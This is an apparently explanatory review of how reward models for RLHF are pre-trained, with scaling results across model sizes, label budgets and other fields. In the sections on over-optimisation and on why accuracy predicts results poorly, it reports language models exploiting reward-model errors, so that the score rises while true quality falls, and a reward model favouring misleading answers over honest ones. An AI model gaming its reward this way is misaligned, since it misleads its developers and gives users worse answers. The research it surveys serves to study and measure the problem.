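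POLAR, short for policy discriminative learning, takes the idea of recognising authors much further. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University introduced it in July 2025 in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. A policy, in this context, is a language model considered as a source of responses. The method works as follows:

1. Take the opening of an ordinary text, between 1 and 1,024 tokens long, and pick two language models from a pool of 131 models and saved training checkpoints.
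2. Have one of them write two continuations and the other write one.
3. Show the reward model the opening and one of the first model's continuations, which serves as a reference. Using the Bradley–Terry loss, train it to score that model's other continuation above the one from the different model.
4. Fine-tune on about 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that people have ranked. The best response becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst.
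5. During reinforcement learning, score each new response against a reference written by a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1.

A small share of the pre-training data comes from instructions and chat models instead of ordinary text. No response is marked as better than another until the fourth step.

Learning to recognise authors only partly prepares a model to judge quality. After pre-training alone, the 1.8-billion-parameter version of POLAR (1.8B below) agreed with human preferences 66.3% of the time. This was slightly better than the 65.5% achieved by using an OpenAI text-embedding model to measure how similar each response was to the reference. Fine-tuning raised POLAR's figure to 74.0%.

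### The smaller POLAR model gained more

To measure what the auxiliary stage added, the POLAR researchers fine-tuned 1.8B and 7B reward models with and without it, using the same human rankings and references for both versions. They then used each reward model to train InternLM3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, and tested the resulting models on 20 benchmarks.

| Measure | Model size | Without POLAR stage | With it | Gain |
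|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average after reinforcement learning | 1.8B | 59.45 | 62.60 | 3.15 |
| Benchmark average after reinforcement learning | 7B | 60.76 | 63.18 | 2.42 |
| Agreement with human preferences | 1.8B | 72.6% | 74.0% | 1.4 |
| Agreement with human preferences | 7B | 76.5% | 76.3% | −0.2 |

The larger model gained less from pre-training than the smaller one on both measures, by 0.7 points after reinforcement learning and by 1.6 points in accuracy. It had nearly four times as much POLAR data (3.6 trillion tokens against 0.94 trillion), which is about the same amount per parameter, and its auxiliary stage used nearly nine times as much GPU time. If anything, these differences should have favoured the larger model.

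The researchers also adjusted the learning rate and batch size for each model, using formulas fitted to smaller runs. Poorly matched training settings are therefore a less likely explanation here than in studies that used the same settings for every model size.

Still, the average difference of 0.7 points is small, and its standard error is also about 0.7 points if we treat the benchmarks as independent samples. The smaller reward model gained more on 13 of the 20 benchmarks, the larger one gained more on six, and they tied on one. Some benchmarks showed much larger differences, in both directions. On Arena-Hard, the 1.8B model gained 13.6 points and the 7B model 8.4, while on WildBench they gained 6.6 and 11.7.

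The choice of chat model could matter more than any of this. The 7B POLAR model led the 1.8B one by 0.6 points with InternLM3 and by 3.6 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers ran the versions without the POLAR stage only on InternLM3, where the 7B model led by 1.3 points. If that lead had been the same with Llama, the 7B model would have gained 2.3 points more from the POLAR stage than the 1.8B model, and the result would have reversed.

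The comparison also uses only one amount of labelled data, and 150,000 ranked examples is a lot. With that many, a 7B model evidently learned to predict human preferences about as well without POLAR as with it, but we can infer little from this about what would happen with 500.

### What the POLAR power law measures

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* also contains a scaling law that seems to favour larger models:

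L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425)

The researchers fitted it to five reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, and the fit is close (R² = 0.99). Making a model ten times larger lowers L by about 9%. Over the range they tested, L falls from about 0.42 to 0.37, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

L is the loss on the auxiliary task, which is to decide whether two texts come from the same language model. A model that had skipped this pre-training would have a loss near 0.69 whatever its size, so the gain on this task would rise with size almost automatically. The law has no term for how much the skill helps once the model has learned from human rankings, so it does not show whether that benefit grows with size.

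A reward model can be better at its pre-training task and still gain less from pre-training. Extending the scaling law to the larger models gives a loss of 0.364 for the 1.8B model and 0.343 for the 7B model. The 7B model should therefore be better at telling language models apart, but it gained less from learning to do so.

A more useful experiment with the five small models would be to fine-tune each on 500 labels, with and without the POLAR stage. This would test whether small models fail to benefit from this objective too. The five models cover the range just below the 2021 threshold of about 1 billion parameters, whereas both models in the ablation are above it. The published results for the five models cover only the auxiliary task.

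### Learning to write both responses

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, June 2025) uses no comparisons in its auxiliary stage. It comes from a different group than WorldPM and starts with a generative reward model, a language model that reads a prompt and two responses, then answers "A" or "B" instead of giving each response a score.

In the auxiliary stage, the model learns to write both responses itself:

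loss = −log P(first response, second response | prompt)

The model writes the two responses one after the other, so it has to predict the second in light of the first. The researchers hope this teaches it how responses to the same prompt tend to differ, which should help when it later has to choose between them. The data needs no preference labels, and a language model can generate it.

The fine-tuning stage adds label smoothing, which asks the model to give 90% probability to the correct letter and 10% to the wrong one. Wang and colleagues show that this is the Bradley–Terry loss with an added penalty:

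loss = log(1 + exp(−gap)) + 0.1 · gap

The gap here is the model's internal score for the correct letter minus its score for the wrong one. Widening the gap always lowers the ordinary loss a little. With the penalty, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2 and rises if the model becomes more confident than that.

Label smoothing can improve a reward model by itself, so the fair baseline is a model trained with label smoothing but without the auxiliary stage. Wang and colleagues trained such models from Llama chat models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using 400,000 labelled pairs. The gains below are differences between their published scores.

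| Test | 3B without the stage | 3B gain | 8B without the stage | 8B gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the training source | 66.2% | 4.4 | 67.9% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 79.0% | 4.6 | 80.7% | 4.4 |
| HHH Alignment | 78.1% | 3.8 | 79.5% | 5.9 |

The average gain over the three tests is 4.3 points at both sizes. The larger 8B model's advantage on HHH Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, is weak evidence because the test has only about 200 comparisons, so 2 points is about four of them. That advantage also shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.4 when the baseline is a generative model without label smoothing.

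On RewardBench's reasoning section, the 3B model gained 8.2 points and the 8B model 5.7. With pre-training on forum votes, the larger model's advantage had been in mathematics and programming. Perhaps judging Stack Exchange answers helps a large model apply technical knowledge it already has, while practice in writing responses helps a small model learn it. But two Llama models are too few to establish that, and they come from different releases, so they may differ in more than size.

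### GRAM with a few thousand labels

GRAM was also tested with smaller sets of labels, from 1,000 to 10,000 pairs on a specific task. After fine-tuning on 3,000 pairs of summaries, it reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000 pairs.

This large saving cannot all be credited to unlabelled data, because GRAM had already learned from 400,000 general preference labels. The baseline, which started from an ordinary language model, had seen only the task-specific ones. The results for the two model sizes appear as curves, and the gap between those curves and the baseline combines the effects of the auxiliary stage and the general labels.

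In a separate experiment that better isolates the auxiliary stage, Wang and colleagues left out the general labels. They pre-trained on 100,000 unlabelled response pairs and fine-tuned on 5,000 labelled summaries.

| Unlabelled pairs | Accuracy on summaries | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | – |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4% | 10.9 |
| General, including summaries | 71.6% | 15.1 |
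| Summaries only | 74.7% | 18.2 |

These gains are far larger than those after 400,000 labels, as we'd expect if the auxiliary stage matters most when labels are scarce. Even data without summaries helped a lot. There is only one set of figures, not one for each model size.

The choice of unlabelled data changed accuracy by up to 7 points, more than any difference between the 3B and 8B models' gains above. A developer with few labels may therefore learn more from comparing unlabelled datasets than from comparing model sizes.

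### Adding written reasons

*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to GRAM by much the same group, trains the reward model to explain its choice before making it. The researchers began with 40,500 human-labelled comparisons that came with written feedback. They used these to train a separate model to write a justification for a preference, given two responses and a label showing which was preferred. They then used that model to add justifications to a million labelled pairs that had none, and trained the reward model on the expanded data.

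The researchers then ran three rounds of self-training on Stack Exchange data without preference labels. In each round, the reward model predicted which response was better, the other model generated a reason for the prediction, and the researchers retrained the reward model on half a million of the higher-confidence examples. Finally, they fine-tuned on the original human-annotated data.

They compared the finished models with generative reward models trained on the same million labels but without the reasons or the self-training. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors without being swayed by style, the 3B model gained 6.7 points and the 8B model 6.5. On JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the gains were 3.7 and 4.1. The larger model therefore gained 0.2 points less than the smaller one on RM-Bench and 0.4 points more on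 JudgeBench.

These near-zero figures are hard to interpret because the 3B model did not label its own data. Wang and colleagues ran the self-training once, with the 8B model, and reused the resulting examples for the 3B model. This may have passed some of the larger model's ability to the smaller one. In RM-Bench's mathematics section, for example, the 3B model gained 16.7 points and the 8B model 8.7, which left them only 1 point apart. If each model had learned from its own labels, the larger one might have gained more.

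The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of unlabelled data, since the finished models had written reasons and extra human annotations that the baselines lacked. The web-text experiment by Fan and colleagues can't show whether the benefit of pre-training depends on model size, because its fine-tuning results cover only one size.

### Replacing human labels altogether

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (June 2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues had language models label data by searching for a set of labels that are consistent with one another according to the model. A reward model trained this way, without human labels, outperformed a human-supervised counterpart.

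The machine-made labels replaced the human ones instead of preparing the model to learn from them, so that advantage is not a pre-training gain. A closer equivalent to the 2021 experiment would be to fine-tune the self-labelled reward model on 500 human-labelled pairs and compare it with a model trained only on those pairs, at several sizes within one model family.

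## Does a better pre-trained reward model produce a better-aligned language model?

It can, but a gain in the reward model's accuracy does not reliably predict how much the language model will improve. Developers use reward models mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. WorldPM led to a better language model when Wang and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, and so did the POLAR stage at both reward model sizes. Yet the 7B POLAR reward model predicted human preferences no better than the version without that stage. So if pre-training improves accuracy more at one reward model size than another, the language models trained with those reward models may not show the same difference.

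### Anthropic's assistants

Bai and colleagues built reward models with the 2021 recipe, then used them to train assistants with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF improved helpfulness and harmlessness far more than increasing model size did. But since every reward model had gone through PMP, we can't tell from the results how much PMP contributed.

According to their accuracy formula for helpfulness data, using ten times as many labels raises accuracy as much as making the model about 140 times larger. If PMP reduces the number of labels needed, increasing model size alone would be a very inefficient way to get the same saving.

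Bai and colleagues also tested whether responses kept improving as their reward scores rose. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained language models against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the language models were exploiting errors specific to it.

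Larger reward models were more robust to this. When small language models were trained against equally small reward models, the 52B reward model eventually gave their responses low scores. Size may not be the only reason, because almost all the comparisons used responses from 52B models, and a small model's responses look quite different.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising a reward model's score after the true quality of the responses has begun to fall. Measuring it with human judges would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and used the large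 one's scores as the true reward.

The true reward depended on d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's distribution of responses has moved from its starting point:

best-of-N sampling: true reward = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d · (α − β · log d)

α describes the early improvement and β how quickly the reward model's errors offset it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the best-of-N formula, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. It falls back to zero at d = 5. Halving β would double both the peak reward and the distance at which it occurs.

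For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as size increased, so larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality declined. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gap between apparent and true reward was almost the same for both.

PMP might provide some of the same protection. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. If this also holds for pre-training, a PMP stage that lowers the loss should produce a better language model. However, PMP uses preferences from a different source, and a reward model can keep errors from that source that don't show up in held-out comparisons.

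### What happens with only a few hundred labels?

Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and larger models did not need many fewer comparisons to improve on that. They add that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI, so it may be specific to their set-up.

If it does hold more widely, it simplifies the question about 500 labels. Reward models without PMP would all perform near the floor, so larger models would gain more from PMP only if they performed better than smaller ones with it.

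The same experiments address whether repeated passes over 500 pairs could have replaced PMP in the 2021 result. Four passes instead of one left the true reward unchanged, while four times as much data improved it substantially. But *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that more than one pass can help, so a developer with few labels should still try repeated passes.

Aouad and colleagues returned to the effect of label numbers in September 2026. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and their three smaller ones learned from 600 to 300,000 of them. For each trained reward model, they found the highest true reward that best-of-N sampling reached with N up to 8,192. The results fitted

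peak gain = a + b · √(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons. With noise-free labels, R² was 0.992, 0.989 and 0.972 for the three sizes, from smallest to largest.

Their explanation is that optimising a reward is like using comparisons to pick the best of many random draws. The best of m draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as √(2 log m), so each further improvement takes many more comparisons. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons adds 0.42b to the peak gain, while going from 30,000 to 300,000 adds 0.34b. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest model almost as well (R² of 0.990), so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula.

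We can learn little from this law about the effect of size when labels are scarce. Aouad and colleagues report how well the formula fits at each size and plot the gains, but they don't test whether a or b changes with size. Their smallest budget of 600 comparisons covers only two prompts and amounts to a single parameter update, whereas 500 expert labels would normally cover many prompts. They also chose the best N using the true reward, which a developer can't see.

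The theory suggests that the permitted KL divergence should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons, so a developer with few labels should stop optimising early. If PMP made 500 comparisons as useful as 5,000, the permitted divergence would rise by about 37%, ignoring the theory's constants.

### Why accuracy predicts the result poorly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Suppose three responses, from worst to best, get scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 from one reward model and 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 from another on the same overall scale. The first reward model ranks every pair correctly and the second gets one of three wrong. But the first gives good and bad responses nearly the same score, so it provides little signal for training.

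Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a language model improves slowly when reward variance is low, however accurate the reward model is. Reward variance is the variance of the scores across responses that the language model is likely to give. The minimum training time grows as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum ten times longer.

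To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models, some trained on that model's own responses and others on an existing dataset of other models' responses. They also took an accurate reward model, the one that defined true quality in the experiment, and compressed its scores without changing their order.

| Training pairs for the reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on the existing dataset |
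|---|---|---|---|
| All from the language model | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from each source | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All from the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| None (accurate scores, compressed) | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass of reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the existing dataset. The best predictor was a combination of the two, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy comes partly from an artificial case, a perfectly accurate but compressed reward model that did worse than less accurate ones. Accuracy matters more in longer training, where the true reward levels off sooner with an imperfect reward model and may then fall.

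The table suggests that PMP's gains on a benchmark could overstate its gains in training. Training the reward model on the existing dataset instead of the language model's own responses raised accuracy on that dataset by 13 points but lowered it on the language model's responses by 7. PMP could have a similar problem because it relies on text that people wrote on forums, which differs from a modern assistant's responses. Researchers could check this by measuring reward variance with and without PMP at several model sizes, which would need sampled responses but no new labels.

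Many of the same researchers ran a larger test in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), training four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even with accuracy measures designed to ignore harmless errors.

One reason is that some errors help. In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre response is much more likely at the start, training with the correct rewards first makes the language model favour that response, and progress stalls. The language model reaches the best response sooner if the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre one at −1. Errors also matter little when they affect responses that the language model almost never gives.

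Reward models with similar benchmark scores can also produce very different language models. *R-Align* (2026) describes two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, with comparable accuracy on three benchmarks. The same 8-billion-parameter language model improved steadily when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed when it was trained with RRM-32B, even though its reward kept rising.

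A reward model's accuracy is a better guide to results from best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, than to results from reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-N results. The benchmark was also useful for reinforcement learning, but performance could drop significantly if the reward model and the language model had different origins. The released WorldPM reward models all derive from Qwen2.5, so their advantage may be smaller for someone training a different family of models.

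The 72B model gains slightly more on average from WorldPM at 7,000 labels, but accuracy predicts training results so loosely that there is little reason to expect a larger improvement in the language model it trains.

### What does a reward model learn from forum votes?

Votes on a technical forum mostly reflect whether readers found an answer useful, which is close to what developers want from an assistant. Bai and colleagues found that after RLHF, their language models separated highly upvoted Stack Overflow answers from unpopular ones more clearly than a baseline model did. This suggests votes and human labels agree to some extent. But the reward models had already learned from Stack Exchange votes during PMP, which may explain some of the agreement.

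Votes also depend on how early an answer appeared, how many people saw it and whether it sounded convincing. An honest "I don't know" is unlikely to win many. On a test of honesty and helpfulness, Anthropic's 52B reward model made its worst errors by strongly preferring detailed but misleading answers to admissions of ignorance. One of those answers gave an inaccurate account of how US presidential elections work.

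The human labels had similar faults, so PMP may not be to blame. The crowdworkers rarely checked facts and often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Length can influence human judgements too. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) reports that human evaluators preferred the longest of several rewritten summaries to a randomly chosen one 65% of the time. Some of the longer summaries may really have been better, but a reward model can't easily distinguish a preference for better summaries from a preference for longer ones. Fine-tuning can correct a bias learned from forum votes only if the labellers don't share it.

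Even careful labellers would struggle to correct everything with a few hundred labels. If one prompt in fifty involves a dangerous request, 500 random pairs contain about ten examples. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, because the more helpful answer to a dangerous request is usually the more harmful one. A reward model that has learned from millions of votes to favour useful answers could make the same mistake, and ten examples may not be enough to reverse it. The 2021 experiment with artificial rankings also suggests that correcting something a model has learned wrongly takes more labels than teaching it something new.

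Developers can improve the odds by choosing pairs on which votes and expert judgement are likely to disagree. Larger reward models may also learn an exception more easily without losing the general rule. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness examples ten times their normal weight, errors on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter reward model but only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one.

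### What it means for scarce expert labels

A laboratory might be able to get only 500 comparisons from specialists who can judge a new model's work. If larger reward models gain more from PMP, the laboratory should combine those labels with the largest pre-trained reward model it can afford, and cheap pre-training data will partly offset the rising cost of expertise. If the gain doesn't depend on model size, PMP may still be worthwhile, but its benefit won't grow to offset that cost. If smaller models gain more, laboratories will depend more heavily on expert labels as their models grow.

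PMP can't supply up-to-date comparisons, though. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was 74% accurate on responses from their earliest assistants, 70% on a better set and 67% on responses from their newest assistants. They also compared two assistants whose reward models had each learned from about 44,000 helpfulness labels, one using only early responses and the other an even mixture of early and newer ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained with the mixture. It is therefore probably best to collect expert labels on the current model's responses and use forum votes for general pre-training.

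Experts could also write comments, which carry more information than a choice between two responses. Scheurer and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 models could follow an instruction to remove specific offensive words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% at 6.7 billion and 1.7% at 1 billion. Size helped much more clearly here than in any of the PMP experiments, but these models are old, and today's smaller ones may do far better.

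For some tasks, developers can avoid reward models by using rule-based rewards, such as checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes how Nvidia trained reasoning models in five stages of reinforcement learning: RLHF with a reward model, then instruction-following, mathematics, code and software engineering. The RLHF stage still helped the later ones by making responses less wordy and repetitive, which left more room for reasoning within a length limit.

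Rules have errors too. Shang and colleagues point out that mathematical checks usually ignore the intermediate steps and that a set of code tests is never complete. They also found that a model given partial credit for meeting either of two constraints sometimes learned only the easier one, but could learn both when rewarded only for meeting both.

The larger model's clearest extra gain from WorldPM was on tests with checkable answers. Developers have the least need for a reward model there, because they can use rule-based rewards instead, so the extra gain matters less in practice. They still need a reward model for advice, writing and many questions of safety.

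## Do tasks other than reward modelling show the same pattern?

Some other tasks show the same pattern, but many do not. In studies of commonsense questions and of learning from new documents, larger models gained more from an extra training stage. In particle physics, the result depends on the pre-training task and the measure of success. With brain recordings, pre-training helped least when labels were scarcest.

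Few studies vary model size, label budget and pre-training together. Some well-known results measure how well larger models perform rather than how much they gain from pre-training.

### Medical records with 100 to 1,000 labels

A study of Japanese medical records, *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues, 2026), has the label budgets closest to those in the 2021 reward-model work. It used dated lists of diagnoses and prescriptions from 32 hospitals. The researchers hid 15% of the entries in the records of 1.6 million patients and trained five models, with 2.2, 4.7, 11, 32 and 101 million parameters, to fill them in.

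They then fine-tuned each model on 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled patients. Two tasks were to predict whether a patient would be diagnosed with high blood pressure or chronic kidney disease within a year. The other two were to predict whether the patient would start taking amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, or pregabalin, which treats nerve pain. For comparison, they trained models of the same five sizes from scratch. They repeated everything on three samples of patients, with three random starting points for each from-scratch model.

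The pre-trained models generally did better, but not at every size, label budget and task. Aratake and colleagues present the comparison at each size as curves and don't say whether the gain grows with size. The best pre-trained model had 32 or 101 million parameters for the two diseases, but 11 million for the two drugs. The larger models were better at filling in hidden entries, so they had learned more from pre-training, but this didn't help them predict prescriptions. The researchers suggest that prescriptions are more regular than the onset of disease because they follow clinical guidelines.

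The models trained from scratch may have been at a disadvantage. The study lists a single learning rate for fine-tuning, 0.00001, and at most 20 passes over 100 patients in batches of eight, or about 260 small updates. Those may be enough to adjust a pre-trained model but too few to train one from random parameters. This would overstate the gain from pre-training, possibly by different amounts at different model sizes.

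### Particle jets: the pre-training task reverses the result

Elsharkawy, Birk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science*, ran a similar comparison on particle jets and published a figure for every combination. They pre-trained models with about 100,000, 7 million and 51 million parameters on 100 million simulated jets, then fine-tuned them to pick out jets produced by top quarks. They used three random seeds and chose learning rates separately for each size, including the from-scratch models.

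Their main measure is background rejection, the number of ordinary jets a model rejects for each one it accepts when it is set to accept 30% of the top-quark jets. The gains below are differences between pre-trained and from-scratch models, calculated from the published averages.

| Pre-training task | Labelled jets | 100,000 parameters | 7 million | 51 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify jets into ten types | 1,000 | +103 | +266 | +588 |
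| Classify jets into ten types | 10,000 | +256 | +481 | +902 |
| Classify jets into ten types | 1.2 million | +1,203 | +729 | +1,485 |
| Fill in hidden particles | 1,000 | +185 | −10 | −62 |
| Fill in hidden particles | 10,000 | +464 | +115 | −195 |
| Fill in hidden particles | 1.2 million | +265 | +126 | +810 |

When models were pre-trained to classify jets, the gain from pre-training at 1,000 and 10,000 labels rose with every increase in model size, much as the 2021 work on reward models would suggest. When the models instead learned to fill in hidden particles in the same jets, the smallest model gained most and the largest did worse than it did without pre-training.

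One reason may be that classification is closer to the target task. Pre-training on classification also gives the model a trained output head, most of which is reused in fine-tuning, whereas a model that has only filled in particles needs a new one. A larger model has a larger head, so training the head from scratch may hurt its performance more when labels are few.

Combining the two pre-training tasks nearly removed the effect of size at 1,000 labels. The smallest model gained 323 and the largest 364, so the difference between their gains fell from 485 to 41. Adding the second task helped the smallest model a lot and made the largest one worse. PMP also combined two objectives, comparisons and language modelling, in equal proportions at every size, so a different mixture might have suited the small reward models better.

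The amount of pre-training mattered too. Elsharkawy and colleagues varied it only for the smallest model. With 1,000 labels, that model's background rejection was 357 after classification pre-training on 100,000 jets, but 136 after pre-training on 100 million. With the shorter pre-training, its gain would have been 324, more than the 7-million-parameter model's. With all 1.2 million labels, the longer pre-training was much better. So part of the smallest model's apparent failure to benefit at 1,000 labels came from too much pre-training. The smallest reward model of 2021 had also seen far more text for its size than the others.

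Test loss gives a different ranking from background rejection. With classification pre-training and 1,000 labels, the loss fell by 0.037 for the smallest model, 0.048 for the middle one and 0.034 for the largest, so the largest model gained least. Background rejection depends heavily on the few ordinary jets that look most like top-quark jets, while loss is an average over all jets. Both measures are valid, so a claim that larger models gain more from pre-training would need to specify which one it uses.

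### When the baseline has already learned language

The medical and jet models without pre-training started from random parameters, unlike the reward models without PMP. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021), a study of commonsense questions, is a closer parallel to PMP. It used three sizes of Google's T5 language model, with 60, 220 and 770 million parameters. The auxiliary data was six multiple-choice datasets about everyday situations, including HellaSwag, and the target was another set of questions, CommonsenseQA.

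They measured the gain as the number of target examples saved, the same idea as effective data transferred. Larger models saved more, which the researchers called "perhaps counter-intuitive", and the smallest model did not always benefit from the auxiliary data. Askell and colleagues reported a very similar pattern for reward models later that year.

Lourie and colleagues gave every model the same number of parameter updates, although they note that smaller models need more updates to finish learning. The small models may therefore have had too little training to show their full gain.

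Counting the labels saved can also make larger models look better. Suppose that ten times as many labels raise a small model's accuracy by 10 points and a large model's by 5, because the large one has less left to learn. If auxiliary training adds 2 points to each at 1,000 labels, then without it the small model would have needed about 1,585 labels to improve as much, and the large one about 2,512. Auxiliary training saves more than twice as many labels for the large model, but the gain in accuracy is identical. The number saved is still the more useful figure for someone paying for labels, but it doesn't show that the larger model learned more from the auxiliary stage.

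The accuracy gains with full training sets were small. Lourie and colleagues trained the 770-million-parameter model on five of the six datasets and then on the remaining one. The gains over training on that one alone ranged from 0.2 points on HellaSwag to 2.0 points on questions about physical objects. Using two collections of general language tasks as the auxiliary data often had little effect or made the model use labels slightly less efficiently.

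The experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which larger models gained more from rewritten documents, also started from pre-trained language models. A smaller test with explanations written by people showed the same trend, though it covered only two documents. The main experiment may understate the trend, because it used one learning rate for all sizes and the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models had originally trained at higher rates. When the researchers raised the learning rate, the advantage of the rewrites grew.

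The trend is less clear across model families. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 3.1 points on factual questions from the rewrites, while a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model gained 1.2. The models also differ in their data and design, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, but it suggests that model family can matter as much as a moderate difference in size.

### Image models and 13 labels per class

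An influential result on images is not evidence about whether larger models gain more from pre-training when labels are scarce, though it is easily mistaken for it. In *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) pre-trained networks with 24 to 795 million parameters on the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The networks learned to match two altered versions of the same photograph without seeing any labels. The researchers then fine-tuned them with 1% (about 13 images per category), 10% or all of the labels.

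| Labels used | Smallest network | Largest network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.9% | 74.9% | 17.0 points |
| 10% | 68.4% | 80.1% | 11.7 points |
| 100% | 76.3% | 83.1% | 6.8 points |

Chen and colleagues summarise this as bigger models yielding larger gains with fewer labels. But every network in the table was pre-trained, so these gains come from using a larger network rather than from adding pre-training.

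With all the labels, pre-training made the smallest network 0.3 points worse than training from scratch and the largest 2.6 points better. The largest network therefore benefited from pre-training by 2.9 points more than the smallest, even though labels were plentiful.

With 1% of the labels, the smallest network reached 12.3% accuracy without pre-training, and pre-training added 45.6 points. The largest network would gain more than that if its accuracy without pre-training were below 29.3%, which is quite likely with 13 images per category. The study also plots results without pre-training for networks with up to 233 million parameters, and says that size appears to help more with pre-training than without it.

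Larger networks probably gain more from pre-training here too, but the small network gained much more than the small reward models of 2021, which seemed to gain nothing. Much of this difference comes from the baselines. Without pre-training, a network starts with random parameters and can learn very little from 13 images per category, whereas the small reward models had already learned language before PMP.

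The small network reached 73.9% instead of 57.9%, with the same 1% of labels, when it learned from a larger network's predictions on the unlabelled photographs. It evidently had enough capacity for the task but could not get as much from pre-training on its own. A developer who needs a small reward model might try the same approach by pre-training and fine-tuning a large one, then using its scores on unlabelled responses to train the small one.

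### When scarce labels make pre-training less useful

*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that pre-training helped more when labels were plentiful, the opposite of what all of this assumes. It studied electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, and compared ten pre-trained models with the same architectures trained from scratch, using between 2% and 100% of the labels for each task. The average gain from pre-training was 0.4 points with 2% of the labels and 8.2 points with 100%. Pre-training helped all ten models only when at least 25% of the labels were used.

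The researchers suggest that a model needs enough labels to connect the general features it has learned to a particular task. A floor effect could produce the same pattern if 2% of the labels are too few for either version of a model to do much better than guessing. Gao and colleagues found that reward models stayed near chance when comparisons were scarce.

The gain may therefore be largest at some middle number of labels, enough for the model to use its pre-trained features but too few to suffice without pre-training. That number could depend on model size. Suppose a large model needs 300 labels to start using what it learned in pre-training and a small one needs 3,000. A comparison at 500 labels would show a gain only for the large model, while one at 5,000 might show a gain for both. The 2021 result would then be real but specific to the number of labels used.

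Results from spreadsheets of numbers and categories are less informative. Mazrouei (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?*, tested one network design on 14 datasets. Pre-training raised the average score by 0.0074 at 5% of the labels and 0.0055 at 10%, and lowered it by 0.0028 at 20%, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The gains shrank as labels increased, which is the usual pattern, but none of the three differences was statistically significant.

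### Larger models that lost their advantage

Two recent studies seem to show that larger pre-trained models are no better, or are worse. In the EEG benchmark, the base version of the REVE model scored higher on average than the large version, and the small version of ST-EEGFormer did better than the larger ones. But these are scores after pre-training, and the study doesn't report that the smaller versions gained more from it. Chen, Peng and colleagues also warn that the models differ in data and training as well as size.

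The larger EEG models may have had too little pre-training data. Increasing REVE's pre-training data from 600 to 30,000 hours, with model size fixed, raised performance after fine-tuning by 6.7 points on people included in the fine-tuning data and 4.2 points on new people. Performance was still improving at 30,000 hours.

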